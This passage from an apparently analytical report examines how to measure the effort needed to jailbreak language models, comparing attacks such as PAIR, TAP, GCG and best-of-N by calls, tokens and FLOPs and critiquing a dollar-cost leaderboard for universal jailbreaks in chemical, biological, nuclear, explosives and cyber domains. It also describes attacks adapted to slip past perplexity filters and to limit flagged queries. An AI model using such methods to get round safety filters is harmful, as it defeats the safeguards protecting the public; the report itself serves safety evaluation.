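Requests still unbroken when the test ends give censored results, so the tester can't include the true number of attempts they need in an average. In the example of the nine easy requests and the hard one, suppose the tester stops after 100 attempts with the hard request still unbroken. Dropping it leaves an average of about 2 attempts. Counting it as broken on the hundredth attempt gives (9 × 2 + 100) / 10, or 11.8. The true mean is 102. Both shortcuts underestimate the mean because the requests that remain unbroken are the ones that take the most attempts.

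Biroli's results show the size of this bias in real data. Fitting each request separately meant discarding 20 of the 100 requests tested on Llama 3.1 8B, mostly because attempts on them had succeeded too rarely. The median request then appeared to need about 8 attempts, compared with about 16 when the fit included all 100 requests and treated those with no successful attempts as censored.

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that handles such data. Medical researchers developed much of it for trials that end while some patients are still alive. The standard Kaplan–Meier method estimates the chance of surviving each step from the cases still under observation, then multiplies those chances together. Suppose four of ten requests succeed on the first attempt. The tester then runs out of money for two of the other six, and one of the remaining four succeeds on the second attempt. The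 estimated share that have not succeeded after two attempts is 6/10 × 3/4 = 45%, so the estimated success rate is 55%. Counting the two abandoned requests as failures would give 50%, and leaving them out would give 62.5%.

The calculation assumes that the tester's reason for stopping is unrelated to how hard the request is. If testers abandon requests whose refusals look especially firm, the requests they keep testing are easier than average and the estimated cost is too low. Setting the same budget for every request in advance avoids this problem.

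Survival methods can also compare conditions. Talokar and colleagues estimate hazard ratios, which show how much a factor such as the attacker's language raises or lowers the hazard. They compare languages within each harmful task, so a language doesn't look dangerous just because its tasks were easy. They found no consistent increase in successful attacks in languages with less training data, unlike many studies of chatbots.

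Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, estimate a lower bound on the number of attempts needed to get an unsafe answer from each prompt, instead of an average cost. They set a target such as 90%, and the bounds should hold for at least that share of new prompts. They tested the method on toxic completions of ordinary sentences, using about 30 million responses from a small Llama model, and the bounds held at close to the intended rate. The method allows attempts on the same prompt to depend on one another, so it applies more widely than SABER. But the 90% applies to prompts as a whole, so a developer can't pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds are correct. The guarantee also fails if future prompts come from a different mix.

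### When extrapolation is unsafe

SABER and Biroli's model both assume that attempt 1,000 is no different from attempt 1. Kazdan and colleagues, like Biroli, exclude attacks that use earlier answers to improve the next prompt. An attacker who learns from refusals may become more likely to succeed with each attempt, in which case a forecast from early attempts would overestimate the cost of a break. The forecast would underestimate the cost if the provider suspended the attacker's account at attempt 200.

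Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe a particular list of requests under a particular attack and judge, so a different list can change every forecast. Halving their list to 80 requests raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, but those 80 came from the same collection. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) raises the related question of whether a test set includes the extreme cases at all. A forecast made from HarmBench may not hold for detailed questions about a weapon.

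Small judging errors add up over many attempts. If a judge made independent errors at the 2.3% false-alarm rate that Timm and colleagues measured, it would mark 90% of unbreakable requests as broken within 100 attempts. Even at a rate of 0.1%, it would mark 63% of them as broken within 1,000. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every apparent success by hand. Their corrections made some of the curves flatten at large budgets, because the automatic test had stopped trying a request after a false success and so could not find a real one.

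A curve that fits well over a short range can also miss a component that matters at larger numbers of attempts. Kazdan and colleagues describe an unbroken share with two components, a large one that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly. As an invented example, suppose the unbroken share after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.02/N^0.1. It falls from 92% after one attempt to 10.6% after ten, almost entirely because of the first term. A power law drawn through those two points predicts 0.016% at 10,000 attempts, but the formula gives 0.8%, fifty times as much.

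Most published forecasts extend the number of attempts tenfold, though Biroli's extends it a hundredfold, and all of them stop at 10,000 attempts per request. Kazdan and colleagues note that developers of leading models need predictions several orders of magnitude beyond that. Because Kazdan and colleagues took 10,000 samples per request, they could not measure success chances below about one in 10,000, and the results at a million attempts depend on those smaller chances.

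## Should effort be counted in queries, tokens or computation?

Counting attempts works well when an attacker repeats one method, but less well for comparing methods, because one attacker may send a prewritten prompt while another uses minutes of computation to generate each new one. Researchers have therefore argued for three units: calls to the target model, tokens and FLOPs. The choice of unit can change which of two attacks appears to take less effort and which of two models appears harder to break.

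### The case for target calls

He and colleagues prefer to measure effort in calls to the target model because every black-box attack has to make them, whereas only some attacks use a helper model. Providers may also warn or suspend a customer who keeps sending suspicious prompts. Anyone can count calls exactly, even for a commercial model whose size is secret. They count refusals and blocked answers as calls, a batch of ten responses as ten calls, and any calls made while practising on the target before the main attack.

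They retested 11 published attacks under this rule, allowing up to 100 calls per request. The targets were two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. Three of the attacks use fixed templates, seven use a second language model to write or revise prompts, and one is best-of-N, the repeated sampling that Hughes and colleagues used.

The ranking of two attacks on Llama 3.1 8B depends on the budget. After five calls, TAP, a rewriting attack that develops several prompts side by side, had broken 60.5% of the 200 HarmBench requests and best-of-N had broken 43.5%. After 100 calls, best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP's early lead is the firmer result because it amounts to 34 requests, while best-of-N's later lead amounts to only nine. The later lead shrank to six when He and colleagues repeated the test with a different helper model.

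The same reversal appears in the average over all five targets on JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful requests. TAP led best-of-N by 36.4% to 27.2% after five calls, the two were level after 30, and best-of-N led by 78.6% to 71.6% after 100. But results varied widely between targets. After 100 calls, TAP was still ahead on GPT-4o, by 87% to 57%, and behind on the larger gpt-oss model, by 31% to 74%.

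An attack with a higher final success rate can still need more calls per success. On Llama 3.1 8B, best-of-N succeeded on more HarmBench requests than TAP, but it used an average of 27.4 calls per request, including all 100 calls for each failure, while TAP used 16.2. Dividing by the success rates gives 28.5 calls per success for best-of-N and 17.7 for TAP.

The table below lists the target-call budgets at which four attacks reached 60% and 90% success on Llama 3.1 8B, along with the helper calls, which He and colleagues counted separately. Helper calls are averaged per request, and the requests came from JailbreakBench.

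| Attack | Target calls for 60% | Helper calls | Target calls for 90% | Helper calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |

ReNeLLM needs very few target calls because it may rewrite a prompt several times before sending it. It also calls a safety classifier after each rewrite, and the table doesn't include those calls. An attacker with a closely watched account and a free helper model would prefer ReNeLLM to PAIR, though one with many accounts and a slow computer might choose PAIR.

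Neither count includes the labour of designing an attack. CodeAttack made no helper calls, but somebody had to write its eight fixed templates, which broke an average of 90.7% of HarmBench requests across the five targets. He et al. acknowledge this gap, and they also leave out token use, prices and multi-turn attacks.

### Discounting later calls

Menon and Cheng discount later successes because each extra call risks detection. Their score, ASR-STEP, gives a successful attack the credit

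1 − c(K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first, N is the most the attack may make, and c sets the size of the penalty. Failures score zero, and the final score is the average over all requests. They set c at 0.2, so a success never earns less than 0.8.

The tests covered three attacks on 7-billion-parameter models. GCG, a gradient-based search, had 250 steps; PAIR, a rewriting attack, had 20; and PAP rephrases the request only once. Each table cell shows the ordinary success rate followed by the discounted score.

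| Model | GCG | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 54.0% → 45.3% | 17.0% → 13.6% | 16.2% (no discount) |
| Mistral | 46.0% → 39.0% | 31.0% → 24.8% | 25.0% (no discount) |
| Zephyr | 53.0% → 45.1% | 60.0% → 48.0% | 60.8% (no discount) |

On Mistral, Menon and Cheng's discount of 0.2 moves PAIR from six points ahead of PAP to 0.2 points behind. With a discount of c, PAIR scores 31(1 − c), so it stays ahead if c is below about 0.194. Menon and Cheng give no reason for choosing 0.2 over 0.19, which would have kept PAIR ahead. On Zephyr, a discount above about 0.34 would put GCG ahead of PAIR.

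PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its score on every model, the maximum penalty, because it ran for all 20 steps in these tests. Its score therefore doesn't show how early the successes came. GCG also ran to the end, but Menon and Cheng counted only the steps up to its best prompt, which an attacker could not identify until the search had finished. The argument about detection also applies poorly to GCG's steps, because an attacker can run them on a private copy of the model, where no provider is watching.

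The shape of the penalty doesn't match that argument either. Suppose the provider has an independent chance q of stopping the attack at each extra call. The chance of completing K extra calls is then (1 − q)ᴷ, which falls most steeply at the start. Under the quadratic penalty, by contrast, a success halfway through the budget still earns 0.95, and most of the loss comes near the end.

Because N is each attack's own limit, 19 extra PAIR calls also reduce credit as much as 249 extra GCG steps. For detection to cause a 20% loss in both cases, q would have to be about 1 in 86 for PAIR and 1 in 1,100 for GCG. Nothing in the experiments supports such a difference. A tester with an estimate of q could apply (1 − q)ᴷ directly to every attack. Menon and Cheng did not measure q and leave the performance of real detection systems to later work.

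### Calls that raise an alarm

Using a single value of q still means treating every call as equally suspicious. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr challenged this assumption in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), which concerns attacks on systems that filter out bad material such as malware. A query that the system flags is worse for the attacker than one that passes, because it can lead to throttling or a suspended account. They found that existing attacks made many flagged queries, and designed attacks that made fewer. The new attacks often needed more queries in total, so a count of total queries would have rated them as worse for the attacker.

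The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Suppose attack A makes 20 calls, of which the provider flags 15, and attack B makes 60 calls, of which it flags 3. If a flagged call counts as *w* ordinary calls, the total effort is 5 + 15*w* for A and 57 + 3*w* for B. A takes less effort only if *w* is below about 4.3. If the provider closes an account after five flagged calls, A uses up three accounts and B loses none.

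Outside testers can rarely measure *w*, because they see refusals but not the provider's internal flags. A model may refuse a prompt that the monitoring system doesn't flag, or answer in a conversation that it does flag. Testers could at least report refusals and visible blocks next to the total number of calls. A provider could also use its logs to report how many calls an attack makes before the first flag.

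### Tokens and seconds

Xu and colleagues add up every token that the target and any helper model read or write during an attack. They also record the elapsed time. They measured 13 attacks on Llama 3 8B, and the table shows eight of them with their success rates on the same model. (Xu and colleagues call CodeAttack "CodeAttacker".)

| Attack | Tokens | Seconds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 889 | 15 | 57.5% |
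| Flip | 2,406 | 10 | 19.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 5,682 | 48 | 66.0% |
| DrAttack | 13,734 | 283 | 15.5% |
| PAP | 13,790 | 48 | 39.0% |
| Best-of-N | 28,781 | 127 | 11.0% |
| PAIR | 74,162 | 112 | 37.0% |
| LLM-Adaptive | 444,005 | 668 | 97.0% |

The largest token count for any attack was 500 times the smallest, but the longest running time was only 69 times the shortest. The attacks also rank differently by tokens than by time. DrAttack and PAP used almost the same number of tokens, yet DrAttack took six times as long. PAIR used more than five times as many tokens as DrAttack and finished in less than half the time. Running time depends on the hardware and on how much of the work can run in parallel, so an attacker can shorten some attacks by renting more machines.

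Token counts can also reverse a conclusion drawn from calls. ReNeLLM made more than twice as many helper calls as PAIR to reach 60% success in tests by He and colleagues, but it used about a thirteenth as many tokens as PAIR in tests by Xu and colleagues. The two teams used different target models and settings, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, many short rewrites can use fewer tokens than a few long exchanges.

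If the average token counts include failed attacks and come from the same mix of requests as the success rates, CodeAttack used about 1,500 tokens per success, best-of-N 262,000 and LLM-Adaptive 458,000. LLM-Adaptive used 15 times as many tokens per request as best-of-N, but less than twice as many per success.

The main weakness of a token total is that it counts all tokens equally, though they differ widely in computation and price. Producing 1,000 tokens takes about 1 TFLOP on a model with half a billion parameters and 140 TFLOPs on one with 70 billion. Prices also differ between models, and providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. A tester can avoid most of this problem by listing input and output tokens separately for each model. Anyone converting the effort into dollars will also need those figures.

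### Putting every attack on one scale

Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate an attack's FLOPs using the standard approximation that a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Processing L tokens therefore takes about 2NL FLOPs. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes a 250-token answer performs about 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs.

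They argue that a FLOP count, unlike elapsed time, doesn't depend on the type of processor or on how a programmer arranges the work. Others can convert it into energy, hours or dollars with a suitable conversion factor. They add that a ranking in FLOPs stays the same in those units. That is true only if the same factor applies to all the computation. An attacker may run a helper model on rented hardware and pay a provider's list price for the target, in which case a FLOP costs more on one than on the other.

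Their experiments cover three attacks, whose costs per step are as follows.

- **Fixed templates:** the target's answer, plus a judge model that reads it.
- **PAIR:** the same, plus a helper model with 7 billion parameters that revises the prompt.
- **GCG:** the target's answer and the judge, plus 128 trial passes through the target and a gradient calculation that counts as three more.

Most of GCG's computation goes into its trial passes. If each pass covers 100 tokens on a target with 8 billion parameters, each step of the search takes 131 × 1.6 = 210 TFLOPs, about 50 times as much as writing the answer.

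Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, most of them against all three attacks, with up to ten steps per request. Four of the models were successive versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The base version was trained only to continue text. Its developers then trained it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and on tasks whose answers a program can check (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). The table gives the TFLOPs needed for an attack to succeed on half the HarmBench requests, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

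| Version | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.2 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 59.3 (100%) |
| After SFT | 52.4 (50%) | not reached (42%) | not reached (31%) |
| After DPO | 40.9 (67%) | 79.9 (75%) | 521.2 (52%) |
| After RLVR | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |

The version after SFT was the hardest to break with every attack, and later training undid part of the gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO used too few examples of attacks and that RLVR weakened careful refusals by rewarding correct answers, but they did not test either explanation. The same pattern appeared on JailbreakBench, which shares some requests with HarmBench. The lost gain is a useful warning because developers normally release the last version. Finding it didn't require counting FLOPs, though, since the four versions are the same size and their success rates after ten steps put them in the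 same order.

### Larger models and safety training

Counting effort in FLOPs makes more difference when models vary in size. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The computation needed to break half the requests with GCG, a gradient-based search, rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs. With templates it rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs. They conclude that being larger protects a model against gradient-based search but does little against templates, which need little computation.

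The success rates give that conclusion some support. After ten steps, GCG's success rate fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, while the rate for templates fell only from 99% to 94%. But most of the 20-fold increase comes from model size, because each pass through a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 times as many operations as a pass through one with half a billion. That leaves a factor of about 1.4 for any extra steps, or somewhat more after allowing for the judge, whose computation doesn't grow with the size of the target. A developer could therefore increase the computation an attack needs by making a model larger, without improving its refusals.

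The judge is also why the computation needed for the template attack seems to grow so slowly. The same judge evaluates every target's answers, and on a small target it accounts for nearly all the computation. Without it, the template attack's computation would also have grown at least 14-fold, provided that the answers were of similar length and the larger model took no fewer attempts. The contrast between 20-fold and 2.8-fold growth therefore depends heavily on including the judge's computation. Some attackers need a judge to guide an automated search, but someone who wants a single answer can read it themselves.

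Comparing Qwen3-4B with its SafeRL version avoids the problem of size, because both models have 4 billion parameters. SafeRL received further safety training through reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21.2 (86%) | 24.5 (83%) |
| PAIR | 31.3 (98%) | 44.8 (75%) |
| GCG | not reached (36%) | 189.0 (67%) |

Safety training made the model harder to break with PAIR but easier to break with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on natural-language prompts, whereas GCG often produces strings unlike anything a person would write. Both results also held on JailbreakBench. Even against PAIR, the original model was harder to break when the attacker's budget was small.

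An attacker who knew all three methods would use templates on either model, because they reach 50% with the least effort. Measured by the template attack, safety training raised the effort required by only 16%. Effort also varied with the subject of the request. When templates were used on SafeRL, harassment, the hardest category, took about five times as much effort as cybercrime, the easiest.

Ten steps is very few for GCG. Menon and Cheng allowed 250. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) allowed 500 steps with 512 candidate changes at each, or up to 256,000 candidates per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried at most 1,280 candidates per request. Their "not reached" results for GCG are therefore censored very early. A search of ordinary length might well have succeeded on half the requests to Qwen3-4B,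 and it could also have changed the comparison with SafeRL.

### The totals don't match the formula

The judge in these experiments has 8 billion parameters, and Ehghaghi and colleagues give the average length of its input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. By their formula, processing 2,000 tokens takes 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 FLOPs, or 32 TFLOPs. Every attempt includes a call to the judge, so no total should be smaller than that. But 11 of the 24 totals reported for reaching 50% success on HarmBench are below 32 TFLOPs, and the smallest is 8.2 TFLOPs.

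The paper's appendix gives a partial explanation. The software cuts the request to 1,000 characters and the response to 1,500 before passing them to the judge. With the judge's instructions, that comes to perhaps 900 tokens, well short of the stated length, and would take about 14 TFLOPs to process. Four of the totals are below even 14 TFLOPs.

The figures for GCG have a similar problem. One step on a model with 8 billion parameters should take at least 168 TFLOPs with the shortest prompts the paper mentions, which are 80 tokens long. But the reported total for the base version of Tulu 3 is 59.3 TFLOPs. The appendix doesn't explain this gap either. The software may have counted fewer tokens than the paper describes.

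Because of these discrepancies, the totals can't be reliably converted into hours or dollars. The discrepancies matter much less when comparing models of the same size under the same attack, because a consistent error in the effort estimated for each step affects both models equally. The results on training stages and SafeRL therefore still hold. Comparisons between attacks are less reliable, such as the finding that GCG took 6.4 times as much effort as templates on the base version of Tulu 3.

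### Does a more expensive attack mean a safer model?

Boreiko and colleagues had counted FLOPs a year earlier and were more sceptical about what a high count means. They studied a filter that rejects prompts made of improbable text, which is typical of attacks such as GCG. The filter checks how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary writing, and they set it to let through 99.9% of normal text. At first, it blocked every prompt from PRS, a random-search attack, and almost every GCG prompt.

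They then adapted five attacks so that each kept only the prompts that would pass. PRS recovered most of its strength, with an average success rate of 82% over ten models, compared with 89% when there was no filter. To compare costs, they counted the tokens that every model involved in an attack read or wrote. (The formula of Ehghaghi and colleagues charges the target only for tokens it writes, so a very long prompt costs no more than a short one.)

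One experiment compared this filter with an older kind that uses a language model to estimate how probable the text is. The experiment used the PRS attack, adapted to each filter, against Llama 2 7B with 50 requests.

| Filter | Success rate | Median TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 34,200 |
| Table of token pairs | 62% | 51,700 |
| Llama 2's own probabilities | 62% | 234,000 |

The attack on the older filter succeeded equally often but took 4.5 times as much computation. The attacker has to check many candidate prompts against the filter, and each check requires a pass through a language model, whereas the table needs only a quick lookup. Boreiko and colleagues think the extra computation gives a "false sense of system robustness", because it hides weaknesses from testers with limited computing power without removing them. Ehghaghi and colleagues, by contrast, see high computational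 demands as a form of protection.

The disagreement is partly about how large the increase is. On a processor that sustains 100 TFLOPs per second, the two attacks would take about 9 and 39 minutes per request. An extra half-hour would deter very few people who badly wanted the answer, though a thousandfold increase might. If the increase comes from a slow way of checking prompts, it will disappear as soon as someone finds a faster one. These figures may also be too high, since they assume that the attacker recalculates everything at each step, when software can store and reuse intermediate results.

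### Costs that the count leaves out

Nobody outside the company can calculate the FLOPs for a closed model. The formula uses the number of parameters, which many developers keep secret, and the number of tokens processed, which may include hidden reasoning and the work of separate filters. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token. If an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the target's contribution to the total FLOPs will be wrong by the same factor.

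Counting calls to the target avoids that guesswork but gives a brief answer the same weight as a long chain of reasoning. He and colleagues let reasoning models write up to 3,072 tokens per call in their tests, and other models up to 1,024. The extra reasoning may be part of the defence. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, measures attack success against both the attacker's resources and the computation the target uses to answer. In many settings, attacks succeeded less often when the target used more computation, but in some they did not.

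Testers should count the attacker's computation separately from the target's. If they add the two together, a model that thinks for twice as long appears harder to break even when the same number of prompts defeats it. The attacker also pays for the target's computation only to the extent that the provider charges for it.

The best unit measures the resource that limits the attacker. For a hosted model, that is usually access, so a report should give the number of calls to the target first and list each helper model's tokens separately. For an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine, no provider counts calls and computation becomes the limit, so FLOPs or hours of processor time are more informative.

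All three units undercount the effort behind attacks that someone has prepared in advance. Boreiko and colleagues point out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a list would count as zero FLOPs. It may also take only one query to the target model and a few hundred tokens. PRS starts from a prewritten template, so its measured effort leaves out the work of developing that template. Attackers can also run the search on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on a model with half a billion parameters and sent the resulting prompts to Qwen3-8B. The attack succeeded on 15% of the HarmBench requests and used a fraction of the computation needed to search on the larger model.

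Boreiko and colleagues defend their accounting by arguing that developers will probably block ready-made prompts in newer models, so such attacks are short-lived. Results for CodeAttack, which dates from 2024, partly support this argument. He and colleagues tested its eight templates on JailbreakBench requests, using a strict judge to score the responses. The templates still succeeded on 86% and 76% of requests for the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in 2025. They succeeded on 33% for GPT-5 and only 11% each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

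## How is the dollar cost of a universal jailbreak estimated?

Using a working jailbreak costs very little, so most of the cost is in finding one. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, which Timm and colleagues published in July 2026, is the fullest attempt to put a dollar figure on that search. It estimates what an attacker would pay in model fees to find one universal jailbreak for a given model in a given domain. The five domains are chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The four main models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

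### 1,500 variants in three rounds

Timm and colleagues collected more than 60 known jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,500 variants. Each variant uses one of 23 core strategies and may add other techniques or a scripted follow-up message. A program drew 1,000 variants at random from hundreds of millions of valid combinations. An experienced red-teamer composed the other 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice. Both sets cover the 23 strategies about evenly, so the expert could not concentrate on a favourite strategy.

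Each domain has 72 harmful requests. Half ask for specific technical information without giving a reason, and half state a harmful purpose openly. A language-model judge counts an answer as a break only if the answer complies, addresses the request, and contains at least half of the harmful details on a list prepared for that request.

Trying every variant on all 360 requests would take 540,000 attempts per model. Timm and colleagues avoided most of them by testing in three rounds and deciding separately for each domain whether a variant should continue:

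1. All 1,500 variants face eight requests per domain. A variant continues if it succeeds on at least four.
2. The survivors face 24 new requests and have to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining variants face all 72 requests and have to reach the 75% bar for a universal jailbreak.

The first round takes 60,000 attempts per model. It rarely discards a good variant. One that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing, compared with 6% for one that works on 20%.

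In the first round, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level, while Gemini and Grok ran at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to break, so this difference probably put Fable and Sol at a disadvantage.

### From success rates to dollars

The cost formula describes an attacker who takes the variants in random order. The attacker first screens each one on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. A variant that passes goes on to a confirmation test of 103 requests, which includes the first eight. The attacker stops at the first variant to pass that test. The estimated cost is

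price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × correction for near-duplicates.

The price per attempt comes from the number of tokens used and the provider's list price, averaged over all variants. The average number of attempts per variant is 8 + 95*s*, where *s* is the average chance of passing the screen. The attacker therefore makes 8 attempts per variant if nothing passes and 103 if everything does.

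The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. The attacker wants to distinguish a variant that works on 75% of requests from one that works on 85%. Timm and colleagues allow a 5% chance of accepting the weaker variant and require an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one. On the normal curve, those two probabilities correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations. The results of a single attempt have a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433 for the weaker variant and √(0.85 × 0.15) = 0.357 for the stronger one. The required sample is therefore

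[(1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6,

which rounds up to 103. A domain has only 72 requests, so a real attacker would have to write more or repeat some.

The formula's pass mark is more lenient than this calculation assumes. Limiting the chance of accepting a 75% variant to 5% would require about 85 successes out of 103, but the formula requires only 78. The formula also adjusts each variant's measured success rate before applying the pass mark. Rates of 50% or less count as zero, rates of 90% or more count as 100%, and rates in between scale linearly from 30% to 100%. With this adjustment, a variant measured at 75% has about a 37% chance of passing, and one measured at 80% has about a 97% chance.

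To find the number of variants tried, Timm and colleagues multiply each variant's chance of passing the screen by its chance of passing the confirmation. They add up the results and divide the total number of variants by that sum.

The last factor raises the cost when the working variants resemble one another. The overlap between two variants is the number of techniques they share divided by the number of distinct techniques they use in total, ignoring techniques common to every variant in the pool. If *n* variants work equally well and have an average overlap of *r*, the factor is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. It ranges from 1, when the variants have no overlap, to *n*, when they are identical.

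Suppose, in an invented example, that an attacker has 100 variants and pays 10 cents per attempt. Ten variants always pass the screen, four of those ten always pass the confirmation, and the rest always fail. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per variant and tries 100/4 = 25 variants, which costs $43.75. Now suppose each of the four working variants uses three techniques and shares two of them with each of the others. Any two variants then share two of the four techniques they use between them, an overlap of 2/4 = 0.5. The correction is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, which raises the estimated cost to about $109.

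The correction is useful for judging how many separate weaknesses the provider has to repair, but it makes the result higher than the attacker's expected spending. Timm and colleagues justify it by comparing the search to finding needles in a haystack, where hundreds of scattered needles are easier to find than one slightly larger needle. But their attacker tries variants from a list in random order, so the expected number of tries depends only on how many of the variants work. In the example, that attacker would spend about $37 on average whether the four working variants were near-copies or had nothing in common.

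The correction also makes the estimate insensitive to the number of working variants once there are many. With an average overlap of 0.1, the correction is 10.9 for 100 working variants and 20.9 for 200. Going from 100 to 200 halves the expected search but almost doubles the correction, so the estimated cost falls by only about 4%.

### Two prices for the same model

The table shows the estimated cost to this attacker of finding one universal jailbreak.

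| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The leaderboard's other figure, the average cost per universal jailbreak found, was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Testing found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini, though these totals appear to count a variant once for each domain in which it works. The leaderboard's estimates with and without screening imply that only about 7% to 15% of the 1,500 variants, or roughly 100 to 225, passed the screen in each of the four domains where Grok was jailbroken.

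Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by average spending, at $24 per jailbreak, but it has the highest of the four finite estimates for finding a first jailbreak, at $206. The most likely reason is the correction for near-duplicates, which cancels most of the benefit of having many working variants. More variants also pass the screen in cyber, so the attacker spends more on confirmation tests. The $24 figure is a better guide to where Grok most needs repair, since the $206 estimate is high partly because there were so many jailbreaks.

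FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), mixes the two measures when it contrasts $58 for Grok with more than $14,000 for the strongest models. The $58 is an average per jailbreak found, while the $14,000 is an estimate for an attacker who stops at the first. If the estimate is used for both, the strongest models cost at least 139 times as much to break as Grok for chemical requests and at least 69 times as much for cyber. The tests found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology, although the announcement describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, also reports that the most widely effective attacks covered four domains.

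Biology was better defended than the other domains on both of the weaker models. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's provider blocked at least 97% of the biological ones before the model began to answer, and Grok's blocked more than 80%. Gemini's provider blocked almost none in the other domains. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave attributes this to developers starting with biology and to dangerous requests being easier to separate from legitimate ones there than in chemistry.

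### What "more than $14,200" means

The tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the number of variants an attacker would have to try is unknown. Timm and colleagues estimate a minimum with the "rule of three". If each of *n* variants has a chance of about 3/*n* of being universal, there is a 5% chance that all of them fail. After 1,500 failures, the upper limit on the success rate at the 95% confidence level is therefore 0.2%, or one variant in 500. The leaderboard lists the dollar cost of trying 500 variants as a lower bound.

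This calculation is valid only if the tested variants are a random sample of those an attacker might try. The 1,000 random variants roughly meet that condition, but the expert's 500 do not. The limit for the random variants alone is 0.3%. At that rate, a space of 100 million combinations could contain up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks that the test missed. An attacker drawing at random from the same space would need 333 variants on average to find one, but would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100.

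The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on attackers' average spending, although Timm and colleagues describe it as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much. An individual attacker could succeed for less. If each variant had a 0.2% chance of success, and 500 variants cost $14,200, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding before spending that much and a 10% chance within the first $1,500.

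All four models have the same dollar bound, including Gemini and Grok in biology, although the formula is supposed to use each model's own prices and token counts. Those prices and counts almost certainly differ. For example, Claude Fable 5's provider blocked every plain request before the model started writing, and an attempt that produces no answer uses far fewer tokens than one that produces a long answer. The identical bounds suggest that the calculation used a common price per attempt.

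The bound also hardly changes with the attacker's method. The table below gives medians over the five domains as Timm and colleagues vary the number of requests used to screen each variant.

| Requests in the screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 | >$14,200 |
| 1 | $129 | $323 | >$13,900 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 | >$14,000 |
| 8 | $164 | $393 | >$14,200 |
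| 30 | $323 | $979 | >$14,200 |

Screening saves an attacker on Grok or Gemini a lot of money, because most variants fail and the attacker can drop them early. It should save even more on a model where every variant fails. Without a screen, each variant takes 103 attempts, so the published bound of $14,200 for 500 variants implies a price of about 28 cents per attempt. With a screen of eight requests that almost no variant passes, 500 variants would cost only about $1,100. The published bound is roughly what an attacker would pay without screening, or if nearly every variant passed the screen and went on to the full test. It is about 13 times too high for the attacker the formula describes, who does screen.

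A bound of $1,100 would still put Fable and Sol above Grok and Gemini in every domain where the latter two broke, but the gap with Gemini in cyber would be less than twofold. The strongest evidence for a large difference is the number of jailbreaks, which doesn't depend on the formula. The same 1,500 variants produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini and none on Fable and Sol.

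### Why a stricter standard lowers the price

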